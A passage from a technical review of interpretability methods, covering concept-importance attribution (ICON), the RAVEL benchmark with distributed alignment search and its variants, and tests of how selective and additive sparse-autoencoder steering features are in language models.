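ICON is the only rule that gets the first case exactly right, but it does poorly on the second. When both concepts contribute equally, it gives 80% to whichever has a slightly larger weight in the sample. The Shapley rule splits the shares fairly in that case, but it gives b 18% in the first case, where b plays no part. Rane and colleagues chose ICON's rule to avoid false alarms when screening a model for shortcuts, which seems reasonable. However, if a concept is correlated with a stronger one on the list,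 a low share is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Tests with known answers

To check ICON against known answers, Rane and colleagues generated simple images from variables they controlled. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images, and 60 of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks on a prediction task and gave each method 500 labelled images and 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that intervening on the concept accounts for. A method's error is half the total absolute difference between the shares it estimates and the true ones, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement.

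Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven other methods. One layer before the output, it was 0.22 against 0.39. At the output, which is a single number, partial R² had a slightly lower error than ICON, at 0.14 against 0.15. Consistent with the argument above, the importance that probes gave to concepts with no effect grew by a factor of 8 to 12 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6. For ICON, the factor was 1.0 to 1.2.

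Partial R² and ordinary regression coefficients didn't show this growth either. They gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, but did so even when the correlation was zero. The protection against correlated concepts therefore seems to come from estimating all the concepts together, which these simpler methods also do. ICON's main advantage over them is less noise when labels are scarce. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it one layer before the output.

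An error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the importance goes to the wrong concepts. The simulation also somewhat favored ICON's convention because the 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of each other, so it hardly tests the case in the right-hand column of the table, where a network encodes two correlated concepts.

The skin-cancer tests are closer to practice. Rane and colleagues trained ten classifiers, pasting the outline of a microscope lens onto between 0 and 90% of the melanoma images in the training set, so that the classifiers relied on the lens to different degrees. The relative importance ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43% across the ten. They then tested the classifier trained without the lens on images in which lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON assigned the lens less than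 1% of the total importance of the listed concepts, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%. A second test used a timestamp that correlated with the lens but appeared in none of the training images, and ICON again assigned it less than 1%.

These tests assume that the correct value for an unfamiliar object is zero. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since a classifier can react to something it never learned to use. The percentages also leave out the unexplained share of the variance, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer examined. In those layers, ICON therefore describes only how the listed concepts divide up about a fifth of the variance or less. At the output, the unexplained share fell to 55% for the clean classifier and 42% for one trained with the lens on 40% of melanoma images.

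### Audits of brain-imaging models

The brain-imaging audits had no known answer, so Rane and colleagues looked for independent evidence. One model predicted from a brain scan whether a person was a binge drinker, with 60.0% accuracy where chance was 50%. ICON found that sex had the largest share at the output and that the outcome added almost nothing to it. Separate probes also ranked sex highly, but pointed to the outcome and several health variables as well. The researchers then retrained the model on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the first model's accuracy above chance therefore depended on the correlation between sex and drinking, as ICON suggested.

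The other model estimated people's age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the model's output to true age, left 22% unexplained, and attributed under 1% to scanner settings and everything else combined. The probes ranked employment status first after age, followed by sex. Probes can be expected to rank employment status highly because retired people are older, so anything that tracks age also predicts who is retired.

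Rane and colleagues took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in all, and tested whether the model's output depended on each one after accounting for age and the other seven. The output depended on the date of the scan, reaction time and alcohol use, which were ICON's top three concepts. They found no significant dependence on employment status or sex. In a second test, they removed a concept's correlation with age from the test sample to see whether the model's error grew. The error didn't change significantly for any of the six concepts they could test. Employment status, the probes' top-ranked concept, was not among the six because the youngest age groups contained no retired people, so only the first test covered it.

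### Concepts with curved or combined effects

ICON assumes that concepts affect activations linearly. It can still handle a categorical concept whose values are arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, because each value enters as a separate yes-or-no variable and can move the activation in its own direction. ICON misses curved effects of continuous concepts such as age, and effects that depend on a combination of concepts, like the cAB term in the earlier equation. Both end up in the unexplained share, along with the effects of any concept the researchers forgot to list, and ICON can't separate the three.

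Combined effects may be common when several concepts are present. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the part of each activation that no sum of single-variable effects could explain. In the third layer, this part was at most 5% at positions where one variable dominated but reached about 45% where the activation encoded variables from several levels of the tree. They knew every variable in advance, so concepts missing from the analysis can't explain the increase.

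### Comparing the directions of many probes

Some researchers train a separate probe for each concept to study how a network relates the concepts to each other. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on the language model OLMo-2 1B, one for each category in Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory divides moral judgement into concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of a sentence with moral content and a similar but neutral one.

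The six moral directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. When Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense and sentiment, the mean was only 0.013. But it was 0.53 for another set of non-moral probes, which all used the same 40 neutral sentences as negative examples. The choice of negative examples can therefore affect the angles more than the choice of concepts. Shared negative examples don't explain the moral result, because each moral probe had its own neutral sentences. Emotional tone might explain it, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional.

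Another 15 probes detected dilemmas that set two of the concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two concerns, compared with about 4% for planes of unrelated concerns, so the effect is real but small. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88% represents moral conflict itself, but notes that the dilemmas are short narratives while the original sentences are plain statements. This difference in style probably accounts for some of that 88%, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

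Correlations in the data can also make probe directions overlap. In the example with a and b, the two probes point in the same direction, although the network encodes only one of the concepts. If most sentences about betrayal also describe someone getting hurt, the loyalty probe will partly learn to detect harm, and its direction will move towards the one for care. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with arithmetic. Probes could read 89% of the candidate cases it tested, but the subspaces for most pairs of concepts aligned more closely than expected by chance, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits.

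The angle between two probes therefore can't by itself show whether the network represents two concepts as related or the concepts are just correlated in the probes' training examples. Labelling every moral sentence for all six concerns and regressing the activations on those labels would help distinguish these cases. So would controlling how often the concepts occur together when building the dataset, as Mueller and colleagues did.

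## Finding one attribute by training against the others

Labels for several concepts can also improve interventions. A causal explanation has to account for everything an intervention changes, and it is hard to change one fact about a city without changing others. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, measures how well different methods change one attribute without affecting the others. The method that did this best was also trained on the attributes it was supposed to leave unchanged.

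### The RAVEL benchmark

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For a city, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. For each attribute, a method has to find a feature that controls that attribute and none of the others.

Suppose a method proposes a feature for "continent". RAVEL tests it with interchange interventions:

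1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run "Paris is in the continent of", but give the feature its Tokyo value at "Paris". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the feature carries language as well.

The sentence about Tokyo doesn't mention Asia, so the swap can only carry over what the model has itself recalled about the city.

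Let A be the attribute that the feature should control, B any other attribute, and m the number of attributes. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the scores after a swap are

Cause(A) = P(answer is Tokyo's A | prompt asks about A)

Iso(A) = 1/(m − 1) × Σ_{B≠A} P(answer is Paris's B | prompt asks about B)

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)],

averaged over many pairs of cities and many prompts. An intervention that does nothing gets an Iso close to 100% and a Cause close to 0%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. Scores near 50% are therefore poor, even though they may look respectable.

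Huang and colleagues tested generalisation in two ways. The Entity split tests on entities that were absent from training, while the Context split tests on the same entities in new prompts. They kept only entities and prompts that the model, Llama2-7B, handled well, so its accuracy before any intervention was 94 to 97%.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by making such swaps work. It leaves the network unchanged and learns a matrix W, whose k rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The swap replaces the part of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by those rows:

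h_new = h_base + WᵀW (h_source − h_base).

With k = 1, this is the single-direction swap described earlier. Huang and colleagues tried values of k from 32 to 2,048, in activations with 4,096 dimensions. For a pair such as Paris and Tokyo, training adjusts W to minimise

L_DAS = −log P(Tokyo's A | prompt asks about A, after the swap).

This loss rewards changing the continent but doesn't penalize changing the language too, so it could be very low even if W covered all the model's information about Tokyo.

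Multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues developed, adds a term for every attribute that should stay fixed:

L_MDAS = L_DAS − 1/(m − 1) × Σ_{B≠A} log P(Paris's B | prompt asks about B, after the swap).

For continent, the sum has five terms, one each for country, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. All five depend on the same W, so the language labels affect the subspace for continent. Joint training can therefore help here, though it can't with ordinary linear probes.

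MDAS still produces a separate subspace for each attribute. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS that divides an activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable in a hypothesis and one for everything left over, so a single alignment covers several concepts. Huang and colleagues learned each attribute's subspace separately, and their method doesn't require the subspaces for country and language to be perpendicular.

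### Results on Llama2-7B

The table gives the average Disentangle score over the five entity types. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. The adversarial probe finds a subspace whose removal makes an attribute hard for a linear classifier to predict. Neuron masking learns which neurons to swap, and its multi-task version has the same extra terms as MDAS.

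| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron masking | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task neuron masking | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The extra terms, which use labels for the other attributes, made DAS better at isolating one attribute, by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new prompts. They also improved neuron masking, by 1.5 and 4.1 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on using subspaces.

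The SAE scored no better than an intervention that does nothing. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues chose its features by training a linear classifier for each attribute and keeping the features with large weights. *SAEBench* (2025), a later set of tests for SAEs, adapts RAVEL by training a mask that selects which features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris. This is a fairer test because a feature that helps a classifier may not change the model's answer. Similarly, a linear classifier at layer 7 identified the continent of 96% of unseen cities, but swapping the adversarial probe's continent subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer to the right continent only 21% of the time.

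For unseen cities, MDAS raised the average Iso from DAS's 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered the average Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%, a trade-off that the Disentangle score doesn't show. MDAS disturbed other attributes far less often, but it also failed more often to change the target attribute. DAS might be better for a researcher who needs a swap to take effect and can measure its side effects separately.

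With verbs, the trade-off was so severe that MDAS had almost no effect. On unseen verbs, Cause fell from 52.3% with DAS to 8.8% with MDAS, and the Disentangle score was slightly worse. For past tense, DAS had a Cause of 92.0% but an Iso of only 11.9%, while MDAS had a Cause of 1.2% and an Iso of 88.4%. This may be because the attributes can't be separated. "Sealed" and "seals" both contain the verb "seal", so if the model forms both from the verb's identity, changing "sealed" to "expanded" also changes "seals" to "expands".

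MDAS also can't protect attributes that aren't on its list. Intervening on a subspace for continent might change the model's answers about a city's climate or population, and neither the loss nor the Iso score would measure that change.

### Which attributes separated

Under DAS, swapping almost any attribute of a city also changed its continent and time zone. For example, swapping the subspace for continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Some of this happens because time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. MDAS greatly reduced these side effects, and it could separate language from continent.

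Country and language remained difficult to separate even with MDAS, as did latitude and longitude. The same two pairs were difficult for all five methods that learned from labels, although the methods had different training objectives.

Separation also depended on the layer. In the early layers of the 32-layer Llama2-7B, the subspaces MDAS found for country didn't work on unseen cities. By layer 8 they could change the country fairly reliably, but Iso was only about 50%. Iso rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. A researcher who looked only at layer 8 might have concluded that the model can't represent country separately from a city's other attributes.

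### Is the method or the model responsible?

If a method can't separate two attributes, it may have missed the model's separate representations of them, or the model may not have any. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because all five methods failed to separate the same pairs. As with country and continent, the model might store only a city's country at layer 16 and compute its language later.

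The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five searched only for a linear subspace or a set of neurons, and only at the last token of the entity's name. If the model stores language nonlinearly, or partly at an earlier token, all five could miss it in the same way.

Latitude and longitude are harder to explain, since neither determines the other. But the answer to both is a number, so the subspaces may partly control which number the model writes in a prompt about geography. Swapping the latitude would then interfere with the longitude even if the model stored the two separately.

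A swap can also succeed when the subspace represents something more basic than the intended concept. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that perfectly controlled whether a model treated one word as entailing another, but it split into representations of the words' identities. The model could compute entailment from those identities, so swapping them was enough to change the answer. A subspace for language could likewise contain mostly information about the country and still score well on Cause.

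A better method could help decide between the two explanations. If it separated country from language where DAS had failed, and hadn't created the separation itself, the earlier failure would be due to DAS.

### Tests on newer models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), repeats the test for continent, country and language on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It reports a single accuracy over all the prompts. Half of the prompts are about the attribute being swapped, so the answer should match the source city's value, and half are about another attribute, so the answer should stay the same. *MIB* trains DAS on this same measure, so its version of DAS is closer to MDAS than to the original.

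DAS again did best. Even though Mueller and colleagues chose the SAE features by training a mask on interventions, those features did no better overall than ordinary neurons. The scores in the next table are for Llama-3.1, each at its best layer.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| SAE features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
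| PSI | 77% | 63% | 67% |
| DAS with an added tanh function | 89% | 79% | 79% |

The random subspaces come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026). A random subspace has little effect, so it gets nearly all of the unchanged half right. It also succeeds whenever the two cities happen to have the same value, which probably explains the high figure for continent. Compared with this baseline, DAS gains 21 points for continent but only 13 each for country and language, and SAE features gain nothing for language.

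The single accuracy also doesn't show how a method failed. An accuracy of 64% would mean that DAS changed the country correctly in only 28% of cases if it never disturbed another attribute, and in more than 28% if it sometimes did.

Muratore and Mathis also tested a new method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI). It learns a subspace much as DAS does, but its training targets come from the model's own answer probabilities instead of a list of correct answers. PSI did worse than DAS on all three attributes in both models. They think this is because the model often spreads its probability across several possible answers in this task. They also warn that other subspaces might pass the swap test too, and that a subspace that passes could change the answer through a mechanism unrelated to the attribute it is named after.

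The bottom row of the table gives the most direct evidence on whether the method or the model was at fault. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two extensions that Hirlimann and colleagues made to DAS. One passes the features through a nonlinear function, tanh, and the other adds a small neural network during training. On Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the best score for country from 64% to 79%, and the other version did about equally well. This suggests that ordinary DAS had missed a good deal of the possible separation.

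But Arad and colleagues caution that flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The simpler version did as well as the more powerful one, which is mildly reassuring, since extra power should help a method that finds variables the model lacks. They still call for more controls, and until someone runs them, the extra 15 points can't show whether the method finds variables the model actually has.

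Another way to extend DAS is to let a second network choose where to intervene. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a network that takes a description such as "the country of a city", reads the activations for both prompts, and chooses which tokens to swap and in which subspace. One such network covered every attribute in RAVEL and achieved the best results to date on Llama3-8B. It builds each subspace by reflecting a shared one:

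R = R′ (I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv),

where R′ is the shared subspace and v is a vector that depends on the description and the two prompts. A reflection changes a subspace in at most one dimension. With the 128-dimensional subspaces that Sun and colleagues used, those for any two attributes therefore have at least 126 dimensions in common. Because v also depends on the prompts, a high score doesn't show that country and language each have a fixed subspace of their own. Sun and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that such a powerful method injects information into the model, and they designed its architecture and training to limit this.

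*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines where MDAS fails. The researchers trained it to isolate language in Llama-3.1 8B, but on new examples its swaps gave the right answer only 14.3% of the time. They then linked two cities whenever swaps worked in both directions. Only about 10% of pairs were linked, mostly within the English-speaking cities or within the Spanish-speaking cities, where about 98% of swaps succeeded. They conclude that MDAS can isolate an attribute by collapsing it into a few coarse clusters.

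The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, even for those clusters. When a researcher swaps the language of two English-speaking cities, the correct answer is still English, which the model would have output without the intervention. So the subspace might carry almost no information about language. This explanation fits Huang and colleagues' results for language on new prompts, where MDAS had an Iso of 90.3% but a Cause of only 20.0%.

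This failure probably isn't a limit of Llama-3.1 itself. DAS scored 70% in MIB, which requires the right answer on at least 40% of the prompts that asked about language, even if DAS never disturbed another attribute. The same model therefore allows more control over language than Li and colleagues got from the subspace they studied.

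## Separate features can still have overlapping effects

Two features can be separate, in that neither interferes with the other, and still change the same concepts. Suppose steering feature 1 raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and steering feature 2 raises positive sentiment by 1 and past tense by 2. If the effects add, steering both features raises each concept by 3. A researcher could predict this combined effect from experiments that steer each feature separately, even though each feature changes both concepts.

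RAVEL tests whether intervening on one attribute leaves the others unchanged, but not whether two interventions combine predictably. Mueller and colleagues tested both properties on SAE features and found that real features behave much like the two features in the example.

### Sentences with four labels

Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from a grammar that fills templates with words to match four labels. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three (positive, neutral or negative) and domain has four, for a total of 11. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present tense, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

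In the main experiments, the researchers raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data from 0 to 1, but kept the test set free of such correlations. A feature that mixes the two concepts should therefore do badly on the test set. The researchers repeated some of the experiments with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair.

The models were Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers compared linear probes with four kinds of SAE:

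- ReLU SAEs set negative feature strengths to zero.
- Top-K SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each input.
- SpADE SAEs compute feature strengths from distances to learned points, which lets them represent concepts that no flat boundary separates.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between two sentences' activations.

They also tested SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

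### How closely features track concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether each concept has a feature that tracks it. For every concept value, the researchers find the feature whose strength correlates most with the label in the training data, then measure that correlation again on the test sentences. The MCC is the average of these test correlations over concepts. For probes, they use the probe's score instead of a feature's strength.

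Probes had the highest MCC until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, when their performance dropped sharply. Their lead over the SAEs was generally large, so Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. Among the SAEs, the SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best overall. The SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well, and were better at finding past tense.

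A low MCC doesn't reveal what went wrong. A feature might mix several concepts, or several features might share one concept. Two further scores distinguish these cases. Both start from a table whose entry R_ij is the importance of feature i for predicting concept value j:

disentanglement of feature i = 1 − entropy of row i

completeness of concept value j = 1 − entropy of column j.

The entropy here is 0 if one entry has all the importance and 1 if every entry has the same importance. If ten features each responded only to positive sentiment, all ten would have perfect disentanglement, but positive sentiment would have low completeness.

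This is roughly what Mueller and colleagues found. In every type of SAE, most features tracked one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread across several features (low completeness). When the researchers trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, performance generally levelled off at about 10 features per concept, although with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at 50.

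Scores of this kind can mislead. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial representations with known structure. When concepts were strongly correlated, the MCC approached 1 even if every feature mixed several of them. The MCC can also be high by chance, since the best of m unrelated features reaches a correlation of about √(2 ln m / n) on n examples, or 0.30 with 10,000 features and 200 examples. Mueller and colleagues largely avoid these problems because their test set has no built-in correlations and they choose each feature on separate data.

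Their design doesn't protect disentanglement scores in the same way. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, a representation that mixed its concepts scored about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept and about 0.80 with 10. SAEs have far more features than the dataset has concept values, so some of their high disentanglement may be due to the number of features.

### Steering one feature at a time

From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that steering would be selective but might be weak. Steering a feature that tracks only sentiment should not change tense, but since the feature is one of about 10, it might not change sentiment much either. In fact, steering reliably raised the intended concept but also changed others.

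For each concept value, they took the feature with the highest correlation and set it to five times its maximum strength in the training data. They added back whatever part of the activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that this error wouldn't count as an effect of steering. Probes at the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of all 11 values. If S_ij is the change in value j after steering the feature for value i, then

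selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

independence of value i = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|.

Both sums leave out every value of i's own concept. Selectivity is high if a feature changes little besides its own concept, and independence is high if the features for other concepts have little effect on that concept.

The denominator of these scores contains only off-target effects, so a perfectly selective feature would score infinity, not 1. A score of 1 means that the off-target effects add up to as much as the intended one. Each feature in the opening example has a selectivity of 2 because its side effect is half as large as its intended effect.

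The sum covers nine values if the target is a voice or tense, eight for a sentiment and seven for a domain. With eight values, a score of 0.3 means that the off-target effects total 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the intended effect, so each averages about 40% of it. A feature that changed every value by the same amount would score 1/8, or about 0.13, so 0.3 is only a little better than no selectivity.

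The table gives the mean selectivity for three types of SAE, with the best single feature in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
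| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The means range from 0.25 to 0.84, which correspond to average off-target effects of about 50% and 15% of the intended effect. Mean independence was similar, at 0.23 to 0.76. If anything, averaging the scores makes the features look better than they are. For example, two features with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.3, which implies that off-target effects total 3.3 times the intended effect. The actual totals are 10 and 2 times the intended effect, an average of 6. But counting each value separately exaggerates the number of concepts affected. If steering shifts a sentence from active to passive, the fall in active and the rise in passive count as two effects.

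Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overlap. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made the Top-K features less selective in Pythia but more selective in Gemma. Correlation may still matter at the extreme. After the prompt "Once upon a time,", steering a science feature made Gemma write about a little girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, Gemma also described the girl as "brave". One pair of examples is weak evidence, but Mueller and colleagues report the same tendency more generally.

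Errors in the probes that measured the effects could also explain the overlap. On ordinary sentences, each probe predicted its own concept well and the other concepts no better than chance, so the sentiment probe wasn't detecting tense. However, setting a feature to five times its maximum may produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data. Accuracy on ordinary sentences doesn't show that the probes are reliable on such activations.

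### Steering two features together

Disjointness is the property that the effects of changing two features together equal the sum of their separate effects. If Δ(1) and Δ(2) are the changes in a concept's log-odds after steering each feature alone, and Δ(1, 2) is the change after steering both, then disjoint features satisfy

Δ(1, 2) = Δ(1) + Δ(2).

Mueller and colleagues compared the two sides of this equation for science and positive sentiment, with feature strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. The R² between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 to 1.00 for every SAE in the table, in both models and at both correlation levels. This would mean c is close to zero in the earlier equation Y = aA + bB + cAB. A small interaction could still exist, because R² stays high whenever the separate effects account for most of the variation.

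The result for SSAEs may be true by arithmetic. The researchers trained SSAEs on the model's last layer, which is also where the probes read. If they steered at that layer too, they added two vectors d_1 and d_2 to the activation, and a linear probe with weights w gives

w·(h + d_1 + d_2) − w·h = w·d_1 + w·d_2

whatever the model has learned. The other SAEs came from the middle layer. Several nonlinear layers lie between the intervention and the probe there, so additivity is a real finding about the model.

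Additive effects are useful even when no feature is selective. In the opening example, a researcher who wants to raise sentiment alone can steer feature 1 by 2 units and feature 2 by −1:

2 × (2, 1) − 1 × (1, 2) = (3, 0).

Sentiment rises by 3 and tense stays the same. As with the earlier pair of interventions that each changed two concepts, this works only if the researcher has measured all the effects and the two features affect the concepts in different proportions.

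The calculation also assumes that doubling a feature's strength doubles its effect and that a negative strength reverses it. A test of disjointness checks neither assumption. *STR* (2026) describes SAE-Targeted Steering, a method by Chalnev and colleagues that relies on a similar idea. The method fits a linear model of how steering vectors change SAE features, then uses the model to build vectors that raise a chosen feature with fewer unintended changes.

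So additivity and selectivity need separate tests. Mueller and colleagues likewise conclude that when two circuits or subspaces don't interact, that isn't evidence that they serve different concepts.

### Features that detect a concept and features that control it

Mueller and colleagues steered the features that best tracked the labels, which might not be the right ones to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which influence what the model writes. They project a feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it would most directly promote, and then compute two scores.

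- The input score is the fraction of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on the list.
- The output score comes from steering the feature strongly after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". It measures how far the top-ranked token from the list rises in probability, with an adjustment for rank.

They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most had an input score near zero, an output score near zero, or both. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. For example, one feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced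 fluent text about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better, but only part of that gain comes from the filtering. On the benchmark AxBench, earlier researchers had reported scores of 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE steering at two layers of Gemma-2 9B. When Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 0.29 and 0.39 without filtering and 0.55 and 0.47 with it. Filtering therefore improved the scores by a factor of about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both.

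Choosing features for their effect on the output didn't solve the selectivity problem. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiments with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature influences the last-layer probe. The steering effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on eleven kinds of side effect and similarly finds that stronger steering generally causes more of them.

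Another limitation is that they steered only the top feature for each concept, although capturing a concept takes about 10 features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) presents evidence that the features with the highest statistical scores aren't the best set to steer, and suggests adding related features that the SAE has split off from the same concept. Steering a group of features might also be more selective than steering its strongest member if their side effects cancel, but the side effects could just as well add up.

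Directions found without SAEs can also detect a concept but fail to control the related behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B with questions about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. But steering with the difference between the groups' average activations made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. A direction built from typical refusal words controlled refusals better, but it was nearly orthogonal to two detection directions (cosine similarities of 0.12 and −0.06). A single direction did both detect and control a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting.

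Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of words associated with it. For a small step v in activation space, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv is the resulting change in the model's score for each word, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. σ(Jv) is small if the later layers mostly ignore the direction v. σ(r) is small if the concept's words are very unlikely in the current context, or already almost certain. The correlation is negative if v promotes other words over the concept's words. An ordinary probe can separate its training examples perfectly even if none of these three quantities is large.

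In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the available dimensions. Shafran and Geva therefore trained probes that could use only the sensitive directions. Across the models, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, while the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell by only 3%. Training for both detection and control can evidently bring them closer together. But the sensitive directions changed with the context, and the same vector could promote its concept in one text and suppress it in another. A single selectivity score for a feature probably hides some of this variation.

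### Learning from pairs that differ in several concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* gives conditions that guarantee SSAE features match the concepts behind the data, even when the data has no labels. Its example compares "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five properties.

The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. The difference between two activations is then

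δ_z = A δ_c,

where δ_c lists the changes in the concepts and the columns of A are the concepts' directions. An SSAE learns to rebuild δ_z from a short list of numbers, under a limit on how many of them are nonzero on average.

The limit on nonzero numbers separates the concepts. Say that sentiment changes by s and tense by p. An autoencoder could rebuild the difference equally well from the pair (s, p) or from the mixture (s + p, p). But when only tense changes, the first description has one nonzero number and the second has two. Over many pairs, mixtures need more nonzero numbers, so the limit rules them out and the method recovers the true set of concepts, apart from their order and scale. Without the limit, the method could learn unknown mixtures of the concepts instead, and steering along one learned direction could change several concepts at once.

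The proof requires that, for each concept, every other concept changes in at least one data pair where the first stays the same. The activation space must have at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which rules out concepts that only switch between a few fixed values.

In a test on words with two correlated concepts, where each pair changed only one concept, SSAEs had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. When two concepts could change at once, the SSAEs' lead was much smaller, at 0.89 against 0.80 to 0.84 for the SAEs and 0.86 for the probe. The probe did better than the SSAE on each of four more realistic datasets, scoring 1.00 against 0.71 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

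Mueller and colleagues' experiments are a harder test because they measure side effects. SSAEs had a mean selectivity of only 0.29 to 0.50, no better overall than Top-K SAEs, which have no such guarantee. Tense and voice in their dataset each have two fixed values and may not meet the theory's requirement of continuous change, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. They also report that the SSAEs' MCC held steady even at a correlation of 1, as the theory predicts, but the proof wouldn't apply at exactly 1 because the two concepts would always change together.

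### Larger models and longer lists of behaviours

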